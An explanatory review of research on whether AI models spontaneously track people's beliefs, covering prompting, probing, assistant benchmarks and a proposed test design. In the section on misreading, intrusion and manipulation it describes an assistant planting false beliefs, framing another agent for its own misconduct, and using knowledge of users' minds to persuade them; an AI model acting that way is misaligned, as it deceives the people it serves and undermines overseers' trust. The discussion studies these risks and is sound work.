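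With a reminder based on its own answers to the awareness questions, Claude scored 96.9% on behaviour. That is about as high as could be expected, since it got 97.9% of the awareness questions right. On these stories, Claude can therefore predict behaviour from a belief. Even when the prompt stated that Mary didn't know, GPT-4o gave the wrong judgement in more than half the cases and Llama in about three quarters. They may be unable to judge an action by what the person knew, or they may be judging the purchase rather than Mary, in which case a reminder wouldn't help.

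General advice to think about mental states had almost no effect. If these models only needed a cue to start doing so, the advice should have helped more. But it may have been too vague to act as a cue, since it didn't specify whose mental state mattered or which fact that person might have missed.

GPT-4o's step-by-step answer about the snake in Emily's toolbox gives this reply some support. The model predicted that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would put safety first. Even though it reasoned step by step, its written answer skipped the first step of checking whether the neighbour could know about the snake. What it wrote may not match how it reached the answer, however.

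### What the reminder gives away

The reminder does more than start the process, so the result doesn't show that Claude had the ability all along and only failed to initiate it. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, the reminder indicates that someone's awareness matters. It also reveals that the person is Mary and that she doesn't know about the mould. The model only has to infer that she will pay for the crisps. Since the other option is that she will report the mouldy crisps, a model could choose correctly by avoiding the option that mentions mould.

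In the initiation formula, an ideal cue would raise *i* to 1 and leave *a* unchanged. This reminder also supplies part of the inference that *a* is supposed to measure, so the 30-point gain in Claude's behaviour score is not an estimate of how often Claude had failed to initiate.

The answer in the reminder did come from the model itself, though, so Claude can infer that Mary is unaware. It can also predict what an unaware person will do, but it doesn't reliably combine the two. This rules out a simple lack of capacity, but the model might either never consider whether Mary is aware or register that she is unaware and then ignore it. Ackerman's experiment, in which models chose actions almost perfectly once they had a list of what each player knew, leaves the same two possibilities open.

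A better test would include the question but leave out the answer. Chung and colleagues found that the Jev system improved mainly because of the question, not the predicted answer. This favours initiation as the missing step, though Jev is an unusual system and the result may not carry over to others. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) gives an example in which the cue also leaves out the answer. A model negotiating over camping supplies correctly says, when asked, that its partner wants firewood, but it offers water when given an ordinary instruction to negotiate. When told to consider mental states, it makes a suitable offer. One example doesn't show how often this advice works, and Gu and colleagues' results show that such advice often fails.

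### Worked examples and extra training

Saxena and colleagues tried more kinds of help on three smaller open models. They define the gap between reporting and using mental states as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

The gap between explicit and applied scores can be small because a model did badly on both. GPT-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, has a gap of only 4.9 points on DynToM, but it got 16.6% of the explicit questions right and 11.7% of the applied ones. Guessing would score about 14%, so the model had very little knowledge to apply.

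They consider whether the model lacks some of the reasoning the applied questions require, or has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently. The second hypothesis covers both failing to initiate mentalizing and failing to connect a belief to an action, so their study can't distinguish those two failures.

Besides the reminder, they gave the models worked examples, which were similar questions with correct answers. For SimpleToM, this was a single answered behaviour question. They also tried test-time training on the same answered questions. Before each new question, they attached a small set of adjustable weights to the model and trained those weights for three steps to favour the correct answers, then reset them after the model answered. These are the SimpleToM results, with the behaviour score before the slash and the judgement score after it.

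| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Worked example | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

All the methods improved behaviour prediction, and the reminder accounted for most of the combined gain from the reminder and training. The results for judgement were less encouraging, as the worked example cut Llama's score almost in half and lowered Qwen's from well above chance to below it. GPT-oss-20B answered every awareness question correctly, but its highest judgement score with any kind of help was 42.2%, when the worked example came from a different type of situation.

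If the examples had brought out an unused ability to reason about ignorance, they should have helped with both kinds of question. Perhaps they instead taught the models how to answer behaviour questions. Nobody in SimpleToM ever knows the key fact, so one example might be enough to teach a model to choose the option that goes with not knowing. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that recovery doesn't prove the knowledge was already in the model, and that their examples from other situations don't rule out a learned preference for certain answers.

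Training on the answers helped much more on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, raising Llama's score from 41.4% to 54.4% and GPT-oss-20B's from 32.6% to 47.3%. Training on the same stories without the answers didn't help, so the gain came from the answers rather than familiarity with the stories. But the training questions were about the same story as the test question, and knowing what one character believes can reveal part of what another believes.

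The models recovered least on DynToM, which follows people through five scenes and asks how their mental states change. Worked examples raised Llama's applied score from 15.9% to 26.8%. When the researchers then gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene, overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B.

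A model that fails even when given the correct mental states seems to lack a capacity, since the failure can't be explained by its not having considered them. That capacity may not be mentalizing, because with the table available, saying how someone's belief changed is mostly a matter of comparing entries. The scoring may also have worsened the results, because the researchers chose the option whose words had the highest summed log-probability, which tends to favour short options. The models also couldn't write out any reasoning. None of the three is close to the strongest current models, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in those.

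### Asking for a prediction first

A tester can ask a player in a game to think about the opponent without saying what the opponent will do. Sohail and colleagues did this in two games, with 251 people and 2,099 runs of four models.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. Models saw the rules and the last ten rounds. A second prompt also required them to predict the employer's choice before making each of their own.

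| | Average earnings per round, ordinary prompt | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

People averaged about 27 on the same scale. Asking GPT-4.1 for a prediction brought it up to the human level, and GPT-5 reached that level without being asked. At first sight, this is strong evidence that GPT-4.1 had failed to start mentalizing on its own, since the request gave it no information about the employer.

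The predictions don't fit that account very well. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini still earned much more than before, so their gains can't have come from knowing what the employer would do.

Predicting the employer's choice first may also have helped DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 by making them less predictable. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could learn to expect shirking. When they had to predict first, they worked in 39.6% and 46.6% of rounds. Becoming less predictable would have helped against this employer whatever the reason for it, and across the groups, those that switched more often tended to earn more. Separating this effect from that of using the prediction would require a prompt that makes a model vary its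 choices without mentioning the employer.

It is also unclear what the models did after predicting. According to the methods section, they then made their own choice, but a figure caption says that the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If a program made that selection, the models in the second condition did not have to act on their predictions, and their improvement would be consistent with a belief disconnected from action as well as with a failure to initiate mentalizing.

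Sohail and colleagues also fitted several models of learning to the players' choices. The choices of people, GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt best fit a model in which players consider how their own moves change the opponent's expectations. Without that prompt, GPT-4.1's choices best fit a simpler model in which players repeat moves that were rewarded. This fit is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 learned that way, because a simulation of the simpler model chose to work in 59% of rounds, while GPT-4.1 hardly worked at all.

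The other game was rock, paper, scissors with arbitrary letters for the moves. The prediction prompt did not change DeepSeek's overall score in this game. With the prompt, its results declined less steeply as opponents became more sophisticated, so it must have done better against the harder opponents and worse against the easier ones. GPT-5, again without being asked to predict, earned more than people overall and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated.

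GPT-5 had its built-in reasoning switched on. Ackerman points out that a model that can write before it acts can prompt itself, for instance by copying out the relevant parts of a scenario. If GPT-5 did something similar here, it supplied the cue that GPT-4.1 had to be given. Prompting itself would still count as initiation, although a game with a named opponent and a record of the opponent's moves is a fairly strong hint.

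Asking a model to think about someone else doesn't always change what it does. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text, with 200 trials each, and found that telling them how deeply to reason about a partner's mind had no reliable effect on their behaviour. Most of the models couldn't produce nonverbal signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when they did, their partners failed to act on them. Failure to start reasoning about the partner unprompted can't be the only cause, since the models were told to do it, but poor signalling may explain the results as much as poor use of beliefs.

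### Why decoding a belief does not show that it is used

Prompting shows only a model's inputs and outputs. To find out whether the model represents a belief internally all along, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activity. In a 2024 study described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion parameters. Their probes could decode what the main character believed separately from what was true.

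Reading a belief out of a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The information may be stored without affecting the model's output. The model may also not store the belief at all. The probe learns from examples labelled with the right answer, so it might compute the belief from other facts that the model has stored, such as who was in the room.

Li and colleagues had a model read a negotiation, copied the internal activity from one of its layers into a second copy of the model, and asked the second copy what the negotiators believed, wanted and intended. The second copy answered best when the activity came from the earliest layers. On one negotiator's wishes, Llama-3-8B scored 37.4% with activity from layer 0 and 2.4% with activity from layer 24, compared with 39.8% in the baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers.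 But activity in the earliest layer is still close to the words of the text, so the second copy may have received the conversation and worked out the answers itself.

Better evidence comes from changing the representation and observing the effect on the model. Zhu and colleagues shifted the internal activity along the direction their probe had found, and the models' answers changed, even on tasks the probe had not been trained for. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used a similar method to raise a small Google model's accuracy at attributing beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Both interventions changed answers to theory-of-mind questions, which connects the representation to what a model reports, but a model could still act without using it.

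### A belief looked up on request

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how a model reports someone's belief. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and had them complete another sentence about what Anna thinks or what is really the case. They could change the colour in the answer by copying a small part of the model's internal activity from one example into another.

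That part of the activity held a colour without marking it as a belief, because altering it changed answers about reality as much as answers about Anna's belief. A different part, active when the model read the question, determined whether the model answered with the believed colour or the real one. So finding "blue" inside the model would not by itself show that the model represents blue as what Anna believes.

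When the text didn't state a character's belief, the model had to infer it from what the character saw. Steele and colleagues build on work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that when a model is asked about a character's belief, it looks back at what she could observe. On this account, it doesn't keep a running record of everyone's beliefs as it processes the text. When the sentence to complete was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna, the model defaulted to the cup's real colour.

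If an assistant works the same way, "send it" may never cause it to look back at what Ana has seen. That would be a failure of initiation with a known mechanism. But most of the evidence comes from models with about seven billion parameters completing short sentences about colours, which is very different from the case of Ana's report, and Steele and colleagues say they did not test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs.

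### From belief to action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides evidence for a disconnected belief. It tested three open models in repeated two-player games, a simplified form of poker, and a game in which players try to identify an impostor. Probes could decode hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, from the models' internal activity just before a move, when the prompt had asked only for the move. In four of five comparisons, the decoded answers were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked directly.

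The models made poor use of the beliefs decoded from their internal activity. Playing the best response to those beliefs would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal activity to push a model towards a particular belief, its moves changed only slightly. Stating the beliefs in the prompt changed the moves more, as one would expect if the internal belief is poorly connected to the choice of move. But it didn't consistently improve the payoffs, so the models also had trouble working out a good move from a belief they were using.

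Some of these "beliefs" require little inference. An opponent's fixed strategy is close to a count of past moves, and a simple predictor trained on the raw record of the game did nearly as well as the probe. But the simple predictor stayed near chance on the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference there. The models also had to give each move as a single letter without reasoning first, and reasoning might have helped them make better use of what they had inferred.

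The same pattern appears in tasks that don't involve anyone's mind. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that a model's internal activity can indicate whether it needs a tool, such as a search engine, even when its decision to call the tool doesn't match. Part of the gap between reporting a belief and using it may therefore be a general weakness in acting on information, which more attention to other people's minds wouldn't fix.

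To decide between the explanations, *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes altering a represented belief while a model plays a cooperative game that requires theory of mind but includes no questions about it. The authors know of nobody who has done this. Sobotka and colleagues came close, but they mostly altered information about cards and strategies, not a partner's false belief. For Ana's report, a researcher would first look for her belief in the assistant's internal activity as it prepares to send the file. If the belief isn't there, the assistant never worked it out. Otherwise, the researcher could change it to match Wednesday's control, in which Ana has seen the new version, and check whether an assistant that was going to warn her now sends the file without comment.

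## Whether helpful and safe assistants need spontaneous mentalizing

An assistant trained to state the date of any file before sending it could warn Ana about the new file without considering what she believes. Similarly, a waiter who reads the order back to the table catches most misunderstandings, even if he has no interest in what the diners are thinking. Whether assistants need to mentalize spontaneously depends on how many misunderstandings habits like these can catch.

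On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models must understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes it as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". This is still an aim, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A model that reliably did what people intended would meet this aim, whether or not it used mentalizing to do so.

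### Requests that leave things out

Someone who asks an assistant to find a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend has preferences they haven't mentioned, perhaps about price, noise or the size of the bed. The assistant has to realize that these exist, work out which ones matter, and ask about them. Otherwise it may book a room that meets the request but that the person doesn't like.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests of this kind. Each model plans a trip for a user simulated by GPT-4o, who gives the basic facts but holds back preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants. The user reveals a preference only if the model asks about the right topic or the conversation stalls, and even then only indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions having a packed schedule. The model can search a database, and finally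 recommends one option for each part of the trip.

Claude 4 Sonnet was the best at asking users about their preferences, but its questions drew out only 26% of them. GPT-4o made the best recommendations, which met all the user's wishes for 36% of the parts of a trip. The average across models was 22%. Each full list of options contained three or four suitable options, ten unsuitable ones and five irrelevant ones, so picking at random from it would succeed about a fifth of the time. Eight of the 11 models did about that well or worse, although the researchers also made some searches fail, which would have lowered the success rate of random picking too.

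When the models could recommend several options for each part, GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 73%, while the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. It succeeded more often by covering more of the list of options, without learning more about the user. In the formula for uncued accuracy, this raises r, the accuracy of a model that isn't mentalizing.

These models, which are now well behind the best, asked users too little. Only 11% to 34% of their messages to the user touched on a real preference, whereas 58% to 84% of their database searches were valid. But they didn't necessarily need to mentalize to ask more, since a hotel can collect the same preferences with a few tick boxes on a booking form.

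### Mistakes the user can't report

A form is less useful when the user is wrong about something. Suppose a programmer asks why a test still fails after yesterday's fix, and the server log shows that nobody installed the fix. The assistant has to infer that she thinks the fix is running. If it accepts her description, it may spend an hour looking for a second bug that doesn't exist. Asking her whether the fix is installed may not help, because she will sincerely say yes.

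The assistant could still manage this case without thinking about her mind, by checking every factual claim in a request against the record and reporting the false ones. It would only need to tell her that the fix isn't installed.

That works because her mistake is visible in her request. Ana's isn't, because "send it" contains no claim that the assistant could check against a log. To find Ana's mistake, the assistant has to consider which version she has seen or follow a rule about files that applies to everyone.

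### Distress and harmful intent

Suppose that in one evening a woman asks an assistant to help her find a new home for her dog, cancel her subscriptions and write a letter to each of her children. She may be moving abroad, or she may be thinking of suicide. Each request is ordinary, and a keyword filter would catch none of them. Unless the assistant considers why one person would want all three at once, it may help her prepare for her own death. But if it assumes she is suicidal and she is only moving, it will alarm her. Gently asking what prompted the changes would suit both situations, but the assistant will ask only if it has noticed the pattern.

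Harmful intent can depend on what a third person knows. A man asks how to make a second phone share its location with his own, as many families do. He then asks how to stop that phone from showing a notification. The second request suggests that someone else carries the phone, that she doesn't know about the tracking, and that he wants to hide it from her. An assistant that treats each question separately could help a stalker.

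A rule against hiding such notifications would handle this case, but somebody has to think of the case before writing the rule. Mentalizing would be more useful for variations nobody has thought of. It would also produce errors, since the man may own both phones and find the notification annoying.

### Who may know what

An assistant that works with several people also has to keep track of what each of them is allowed to know. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents that all run on the same model. In one, an HR agent plans layoffs with a manager and a finance agent, and must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave. The agents can write to everyone or send private messages. GPT-5.2 then judges whether they shared what they should, asked for what they needed, kept their secrets and worked quickly, and these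 judgments are combined into a score from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with three kinds of help. One was a checklist for the agent to go through before each message, covering its progress, its choice of channel and the risk of a leak. The other two required the agent to write down what every other agent knew, wanted and thought, one from scratch at each turn and the other in a running record. The table gives the rate of serious privacy violations as a percentage.

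| | Plain prompt | Privacy checklist | Others' minds, from scratch | Others' minds, running record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.3 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Telling GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick to consider the other agents' minds removed most of the two models' violations, which suggests that they had not already been doing so. The running record raised GPT-4o's combined score from 0.15 to 0.40. Keeping notes might help regardless of their subject, so GPT-4o was also tested while keeping a similar record of its own plans. Its violation rate then fell only to 7.1%, and its combined score reached 0.33. Most of the improvement in privacy therefore came from attention to the other agents.

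GPT-5 is the main exception. It was the strongest model in the study, and it leaked least with the checklist, which contained no instruction to model anyone. This is some reason to think that capable models need good rules more than they need mentalizing, at least when the rules are easy to follow. The scenarios make them unusually easy to follow, because every agent receives a list of what it may and may not share. People seldom give an assistant such a list, so it has to work out for itself that a manager doesn't know about a colleague's illness, and that the colleague may not want the manager to know.

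The agents had no list of what to ask, and asking was what they did worst. GPT-5 never scored above 0.29 for asking, and no model scored above 0.32 with any of the four prompts in the table. In about 80% of the failures, the agent had asked nobody. This looks like a failure of initiation, but the missing step may have had little to do with other minds, since an agent has to notice what it doesn't know itself before it can ask a useful question. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for asking when it kept a record of its own plans and 0.27 when it kept a record of the others' beliefs.

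### Do better test scores mean better help?

If assistants need mentalizing, models with higher false-belief scores should be more helpful. But a correlation would be weak evidence, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A convincing study would have to compare models of similar general ability, or improve one model's mentalizing and see whether it becomes more helpful.

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) did the first half of this. Its procedure goes through a story step by step and records what each character could observe. It updates a character's beliefs only from those observations, predicts actions from beliefs and goals, and rejects any answer that would require the character to know something they hadn't seen or heard about. With this procedure, Claude Opus averaged 95.9% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 rose from 72.6% to 95.6%. But the "users"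 in the title are characters in stories, some much like Sally, and the models only answered questions about them. The study measured accuracy when a question supplied the cue to think about mental states, and did not test how well the models helped users.

The procedure shows how much of mentalizing a developer can turn into rules. With it, the small open model Qwen3-14B went from 45.9% to about 95%, almost level with GPT-5.4, so the program must account for much of the performance. Asking models to organize their own reasoning in a similar way was far less effective, raising GPT-5.4 only to 77.7% and lowering the even smaller Qwen3-8B from 51.9% to 37.8%.

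A company could run such a procedure on every request, and its assistant would then always consider the user's beliefs without having to do so spontaneously. But a benchmark question specifies whose mind matters and lists the possible answers. For "send it", the program would have to select which of Ana's many beliefs to reconstruct.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared answers with actions more directly, though the actions didn't involve helping anyone. They reversed the Sally-Anne test by having the model give a character a particular belief, which it does by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. Each of the 600 tasks also has a version in which the model only answers questions about a story with the same outcome. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times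 lower when it had to act than when it only answered questions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, or at least the difference didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Question scores can therefore predict actions better for some models than for others.

### When a habit is enough

The case for habits can be made more exact by counting costs. Let p be the share of requests in which the user is out of date, M the cost of failing to warn them, and W the cost of a needless warning. An assistant that never warns anyone costs pM per request on average, and one that always warns costs (1 − p)W. An assistant that tracks beliefs imperfectly will catch a share h of the real cases and give needless warnings in a share f of the others, so

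cost = p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fW

Suppose users are out of date in 2% of requests, and the tracking assistant catches 90% of these while warning needlessly in 5% of the rest. If a needless warning costs 1 unit, the average costs per request are:

| Cost of a missed warning | Never warn | Always warn | Track beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 0.98 | 2.05 |

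The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. When a mistake would be disastrous, a blanket rule works better than imperfect mentalizing, which is a good reason for surgical teams to read checklists aloud. When a mistake hardly matters, the assistant should say nothing. Mentalizing is worthwhile between these extremes, where much office work probably falls. The calculation also overstates the value of the blanket rule, because people who get 49 needless warnings for every useful one may stop reading them.

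An assistant may also succeed because people make its job easier. In the persuasion game of Moore and colleagues, o3 won only 6% of games against the rational program when it couldn't see the program's information and preferences. When human targets played the program's part, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. When targets followed their own opinions, o3 succeeded in 43% and human persuaders in 37%. Neither difference between o3 and the human persuaders was statistically reliable, and o3 played only 43 and 23 of these games, respectively, but it succeeded far more often than it had against the program.

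o3 asked the role-playing targets an average of just 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. According to the paper's calculations, the rational program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of games if given the same information as these targets. The figure was also 2% for human persuaders, so neither they nor o3 were winning through carefully planned disclosure. Part of the explanation is that human targets could volunteer information that the program did not, for instance by asking which option was best for the environment.

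This is good evidence that a model can achieve a social effect without the planning form of theory of mind that the game was designed to measure. That form may matter little for an assistant whose users know what they want and say so. But the study counted a success whenever the target chose what the persuader wanted, whereas an assistant succeeds only if the user gets what the user wants. People can also volunteer only what they know, so Ana can't mention that she has missed Tuesday's version.

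### Misreading, intrusion and manipulation

An assistant that infers things without being asked will sometimes be wrong, and the user may not find out. If it wrongly assumes Ana meant Monday's version and sends that without telling her, she can't correct the mistake. Even a correct inference can be unwelcome. Someone whose calendar shows three hospital appointments may not want an assistant to start writing to them in a softer tone.

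The new Model Spec covers part of this problem. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". One of its examples is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may mention that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, the model should tell Ana about the replacement and let her choose.

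That is sensible advice for files and emails. It is harder to apply to the woman who is giving away her dog, because raising the possibility of suicide could be intrusive. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The guidance on context may also conflict with this advice. By his account, it tells models to work what they know about a user into their answers silently or naturally where possible, which would make a wrong inference harder for the user to notice.

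Manipulation is a more serious risk, because someone who knows what another person believes can exploit that belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks set by Slater and colleagues and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. Slater and colleagues point out that an assistant could use this ability to make sure a user notices that a friend's flight is late. The assistant could also leave evidence that makes another agent look responsible for the assistant's own misconduct.

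All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it isn't very reassuring. Creating a false belief takes more planning, because the model has to keep a character from seeing something, and models are getting better at planning. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to produce, so we can't tell from the results which beliefs a model would choose to give people.

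Discouraging models from mentalizing would not remove the risk, since o3 could persuade people while asking them almost nothing. But information about a person's mind may make a persuader more effective. With targets who followed their own opinions, o3 succeeded in 43% of games when it had no information about their views and 94% when it could see their survey answers. The second figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. If the difference holds up, an assistant that models each user's beliefs to help them would also be collecting information that makes it better at influencing them.

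### Tracking intent and caring about it

Understanding what people believe and want does not imply wanting to help them. A swindler, for example, may understand a victim's beliefs better than the victim's friends do. A test of spontaneous mentalizing measures at most this understanding, so an assistant could get an excellent score and still take advantage of Ana's mistake after noticing it.

Concern for the user isn't enough either. An assistant could care a lot about Ana's interests and still send a file she didn't mean to send, because it never considered what she had seen. Training it to care more wouldn't correct that, and might only make it warn her more often about everything.

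The five values in OpenAI's guidance include care, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But OpenAI writes in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This restricts what a model may do out of concern for people, but the model still needs to understand them. For example, to follow an instruction about a report, it has to identify which report the person means.

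The two faults can produce the same behavior. An assistant that sends Tuesday's file without comment may not have noticed that Ana hadn't seen it, or it may have noticed and given more weight to finishing the job. If the same assistant reliably warns her when it has plenty of time but stops when it is rewarded for speed, a lack of mentalizing is probably not the main problem.

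## How to test for spontaneous mentalizing

Asking an assistant what Ana believes prompts it to think about her. But if the tester doesn't ask and the assistant doesn't mention her belief, the tester can't tell whether the assistant overlooked it or couldn't work it out. The test therefore needs two versions of the same task that differ only in whether they include a cue to consider her belief. Psychologists have built paired tasks like this for people.

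### Two versions of one task

In *Measuring Mentalizing Ability* (2016), Nijhof, Brass and colleagues showed adults 14-second cartoons in which Buzz Lightyear, a toy spaceman, puts a ball on a table. The ball rolls behind a screen and may stay there or roll away. Buzz leaves at some point and may miss the ball's last move. After he returns, the screen drops, and the viewer presses a key as fast as possible if the ball is there. The ball is there half the time, at random, regardless of what happened earlier.

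Viewers can do this without thinking about Buzz, but his belief might still affect how fast they react. Viewers who think the ball has gone will be surprised to see it, but they should react a little faster if they have also registered that Buzz expects it. The researchers therefore compared films in which neither the viewer nor Buzz expected the ball with films in which only Buzz did.

The two versions of the task differed only in a question that followed a fifth of the films. In one version, the question was whether Buzz had a blue cap. In the other, it was whether he thought the ball was behind the screen, and the researchers told participants to keep track of his belief. Both questions gave participants something to remember about Buzz. In an earlier study, only the cued group had to answer an extra question, so the cued task was also more work.

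All participants did the cap version first, because a question about beliefs would have revealed the study's purpose. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether they had guessed it. Excluding the three who had, and six others who did badly on the questions, left 28 of the original 37 participants.

These 28 people reacted about 7 milliseconds faster when Buzz expected the ball (p = 0.02), and the pattern of reaction times did not differ reliably between the versions (p = 0.50). Nijhof and colleagues conclude that people process beliefs to the same extent whether or not anyone asks about them.

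The data are too imprecise for that. The published standard error implies that the difference between the versions is uncertain by about 11 milliseconds either way, so the question could have doubled the effect without the study detecting it. The size of a person's effect in one version also didn't predict its size in the other (r = −0.02). That might mean that the versions measure different abilities, but each person saw the ball in only ten films of each kind per version, which is too few to measure a 7-millisecond effect in one person.

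It is also unclear whether the effect comes from mentalizing. Viewers pressed another key when Buzz left, and critics of the original version of this task attribute its results to the timing of that keypress. Nijhof and colleagues reply that the keypress came more than three seconds before the ball appeared, and that its speed did not correlate with the reaction to the ball. *Fragile Mentalizing* reports no behavioural or neural markers of social cognition in an online version of the task combined with a procedure for inducing stress.

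The design is better than the measure, and a tester can keep the design without using the measure. An assistant working on a task does things that are much easier to score than a difference of 7 milliseconds.

### The same design for an assistant

To test an assistant, the tester can replace the cartoon with an ordinary request. Ana gives the assistant several errands, including "send the final report to the client", and the assistant can read a log with a couple of hundred entries. The tester varies whether Ana's belief is true or false and whether the instructions contain a cue, which gives four conditions.

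In the false-belief log, Ana opens the report on Monday, Ben replaces it on Tuesday, and Ana opens a budget in another folder on Wednesday. The true-belief log is the same, except that on Wednesday she opens the report again instead of the budget.

The cue is the sentence "Before you act, consider what Ana believes about the report" in the instructions. It identifies whose beliefs matter but, unlike the reminders in the SimpleToM experiments, doesn't state what she believes. The uncued version also needs a sentence, such as "Before you act, consider what format the report is in," which serves the same purpose as the question about the cap. Without it, the cued assistant might do better simply because it was told to think before acting.

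The score is whether the assistant tells Ana, before sending anything, that the file has changed since she last opened it. Whoever reads the replies should not know which cell they come from. Suppose the tester runs 100 different cases in each cell, with these invented results:

| Cell | Ana's last look at the report | Added sentence | Right action | Warnings in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, uncued | Monday, before the replacement | About the file format | Tell her, then send | 60 |
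| True belief, uncued | Wednesday, after the replacement | About the file format | Send without a warning | 10 |
| False belief, cued | Monday, before the replacement | About what Ana believes | Tell her, then send | 95 |
| True belief, cued | Wednesday, after the replacement | About what Ana believes | Send without a warning | 10 |

With a cue, this assistant nearly always catches Ana's mistake, so it can read the log, work out what she missed and see why it matters. Without the cue, it misses 40 cases in 100. It gives few needless warnings in either version, so the cue does not just make it warn more indiscriminately.

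A score like this can still come from submentalizing, such as a rule to warn whenever the last person to touch a file isn't the one asking for it. Some true-belief cases should therefore let Ana learn of the change in another way. Ben might have emailed her about it, or she might have asked him to make the change in a meeting and thanked him afterwards. An assistant that relies on the rule will warn her anyway.

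### Why the true-belief cases matter

Assistants designed to offer help unasked tend to offer too much. In *HALO* (2026), a test of ten models in everyday situations, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or did too much. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) distinguishes two faults in phone assistants: false passivity and unwarranted intervention. In one case of false passivity, the assistant did nothing at 8:10 a.m., when the user normally checks the weather. But an assistant can learn such a routine without considering anyone's false beliefs.

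A test with only false-belief cases would reward an assistant that warns Ana too often. Suppose an assistant warns her in 95 of 100 uncued false-belief cases and in 75 of 100 true-belief ones. It catches far more mistakes than the assistant in the table, but mostly because it usually warns her whether or not she is mistaken.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each case gives the assistant some amount of evidence that Ana is out of date. The amount varies from case to case, following one bell curve for false-belief cases and a lower one for true-belief cases, and the assistant warns her whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

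d′ = z(warning rate when her belief is false) − z(warning rate when it is true)

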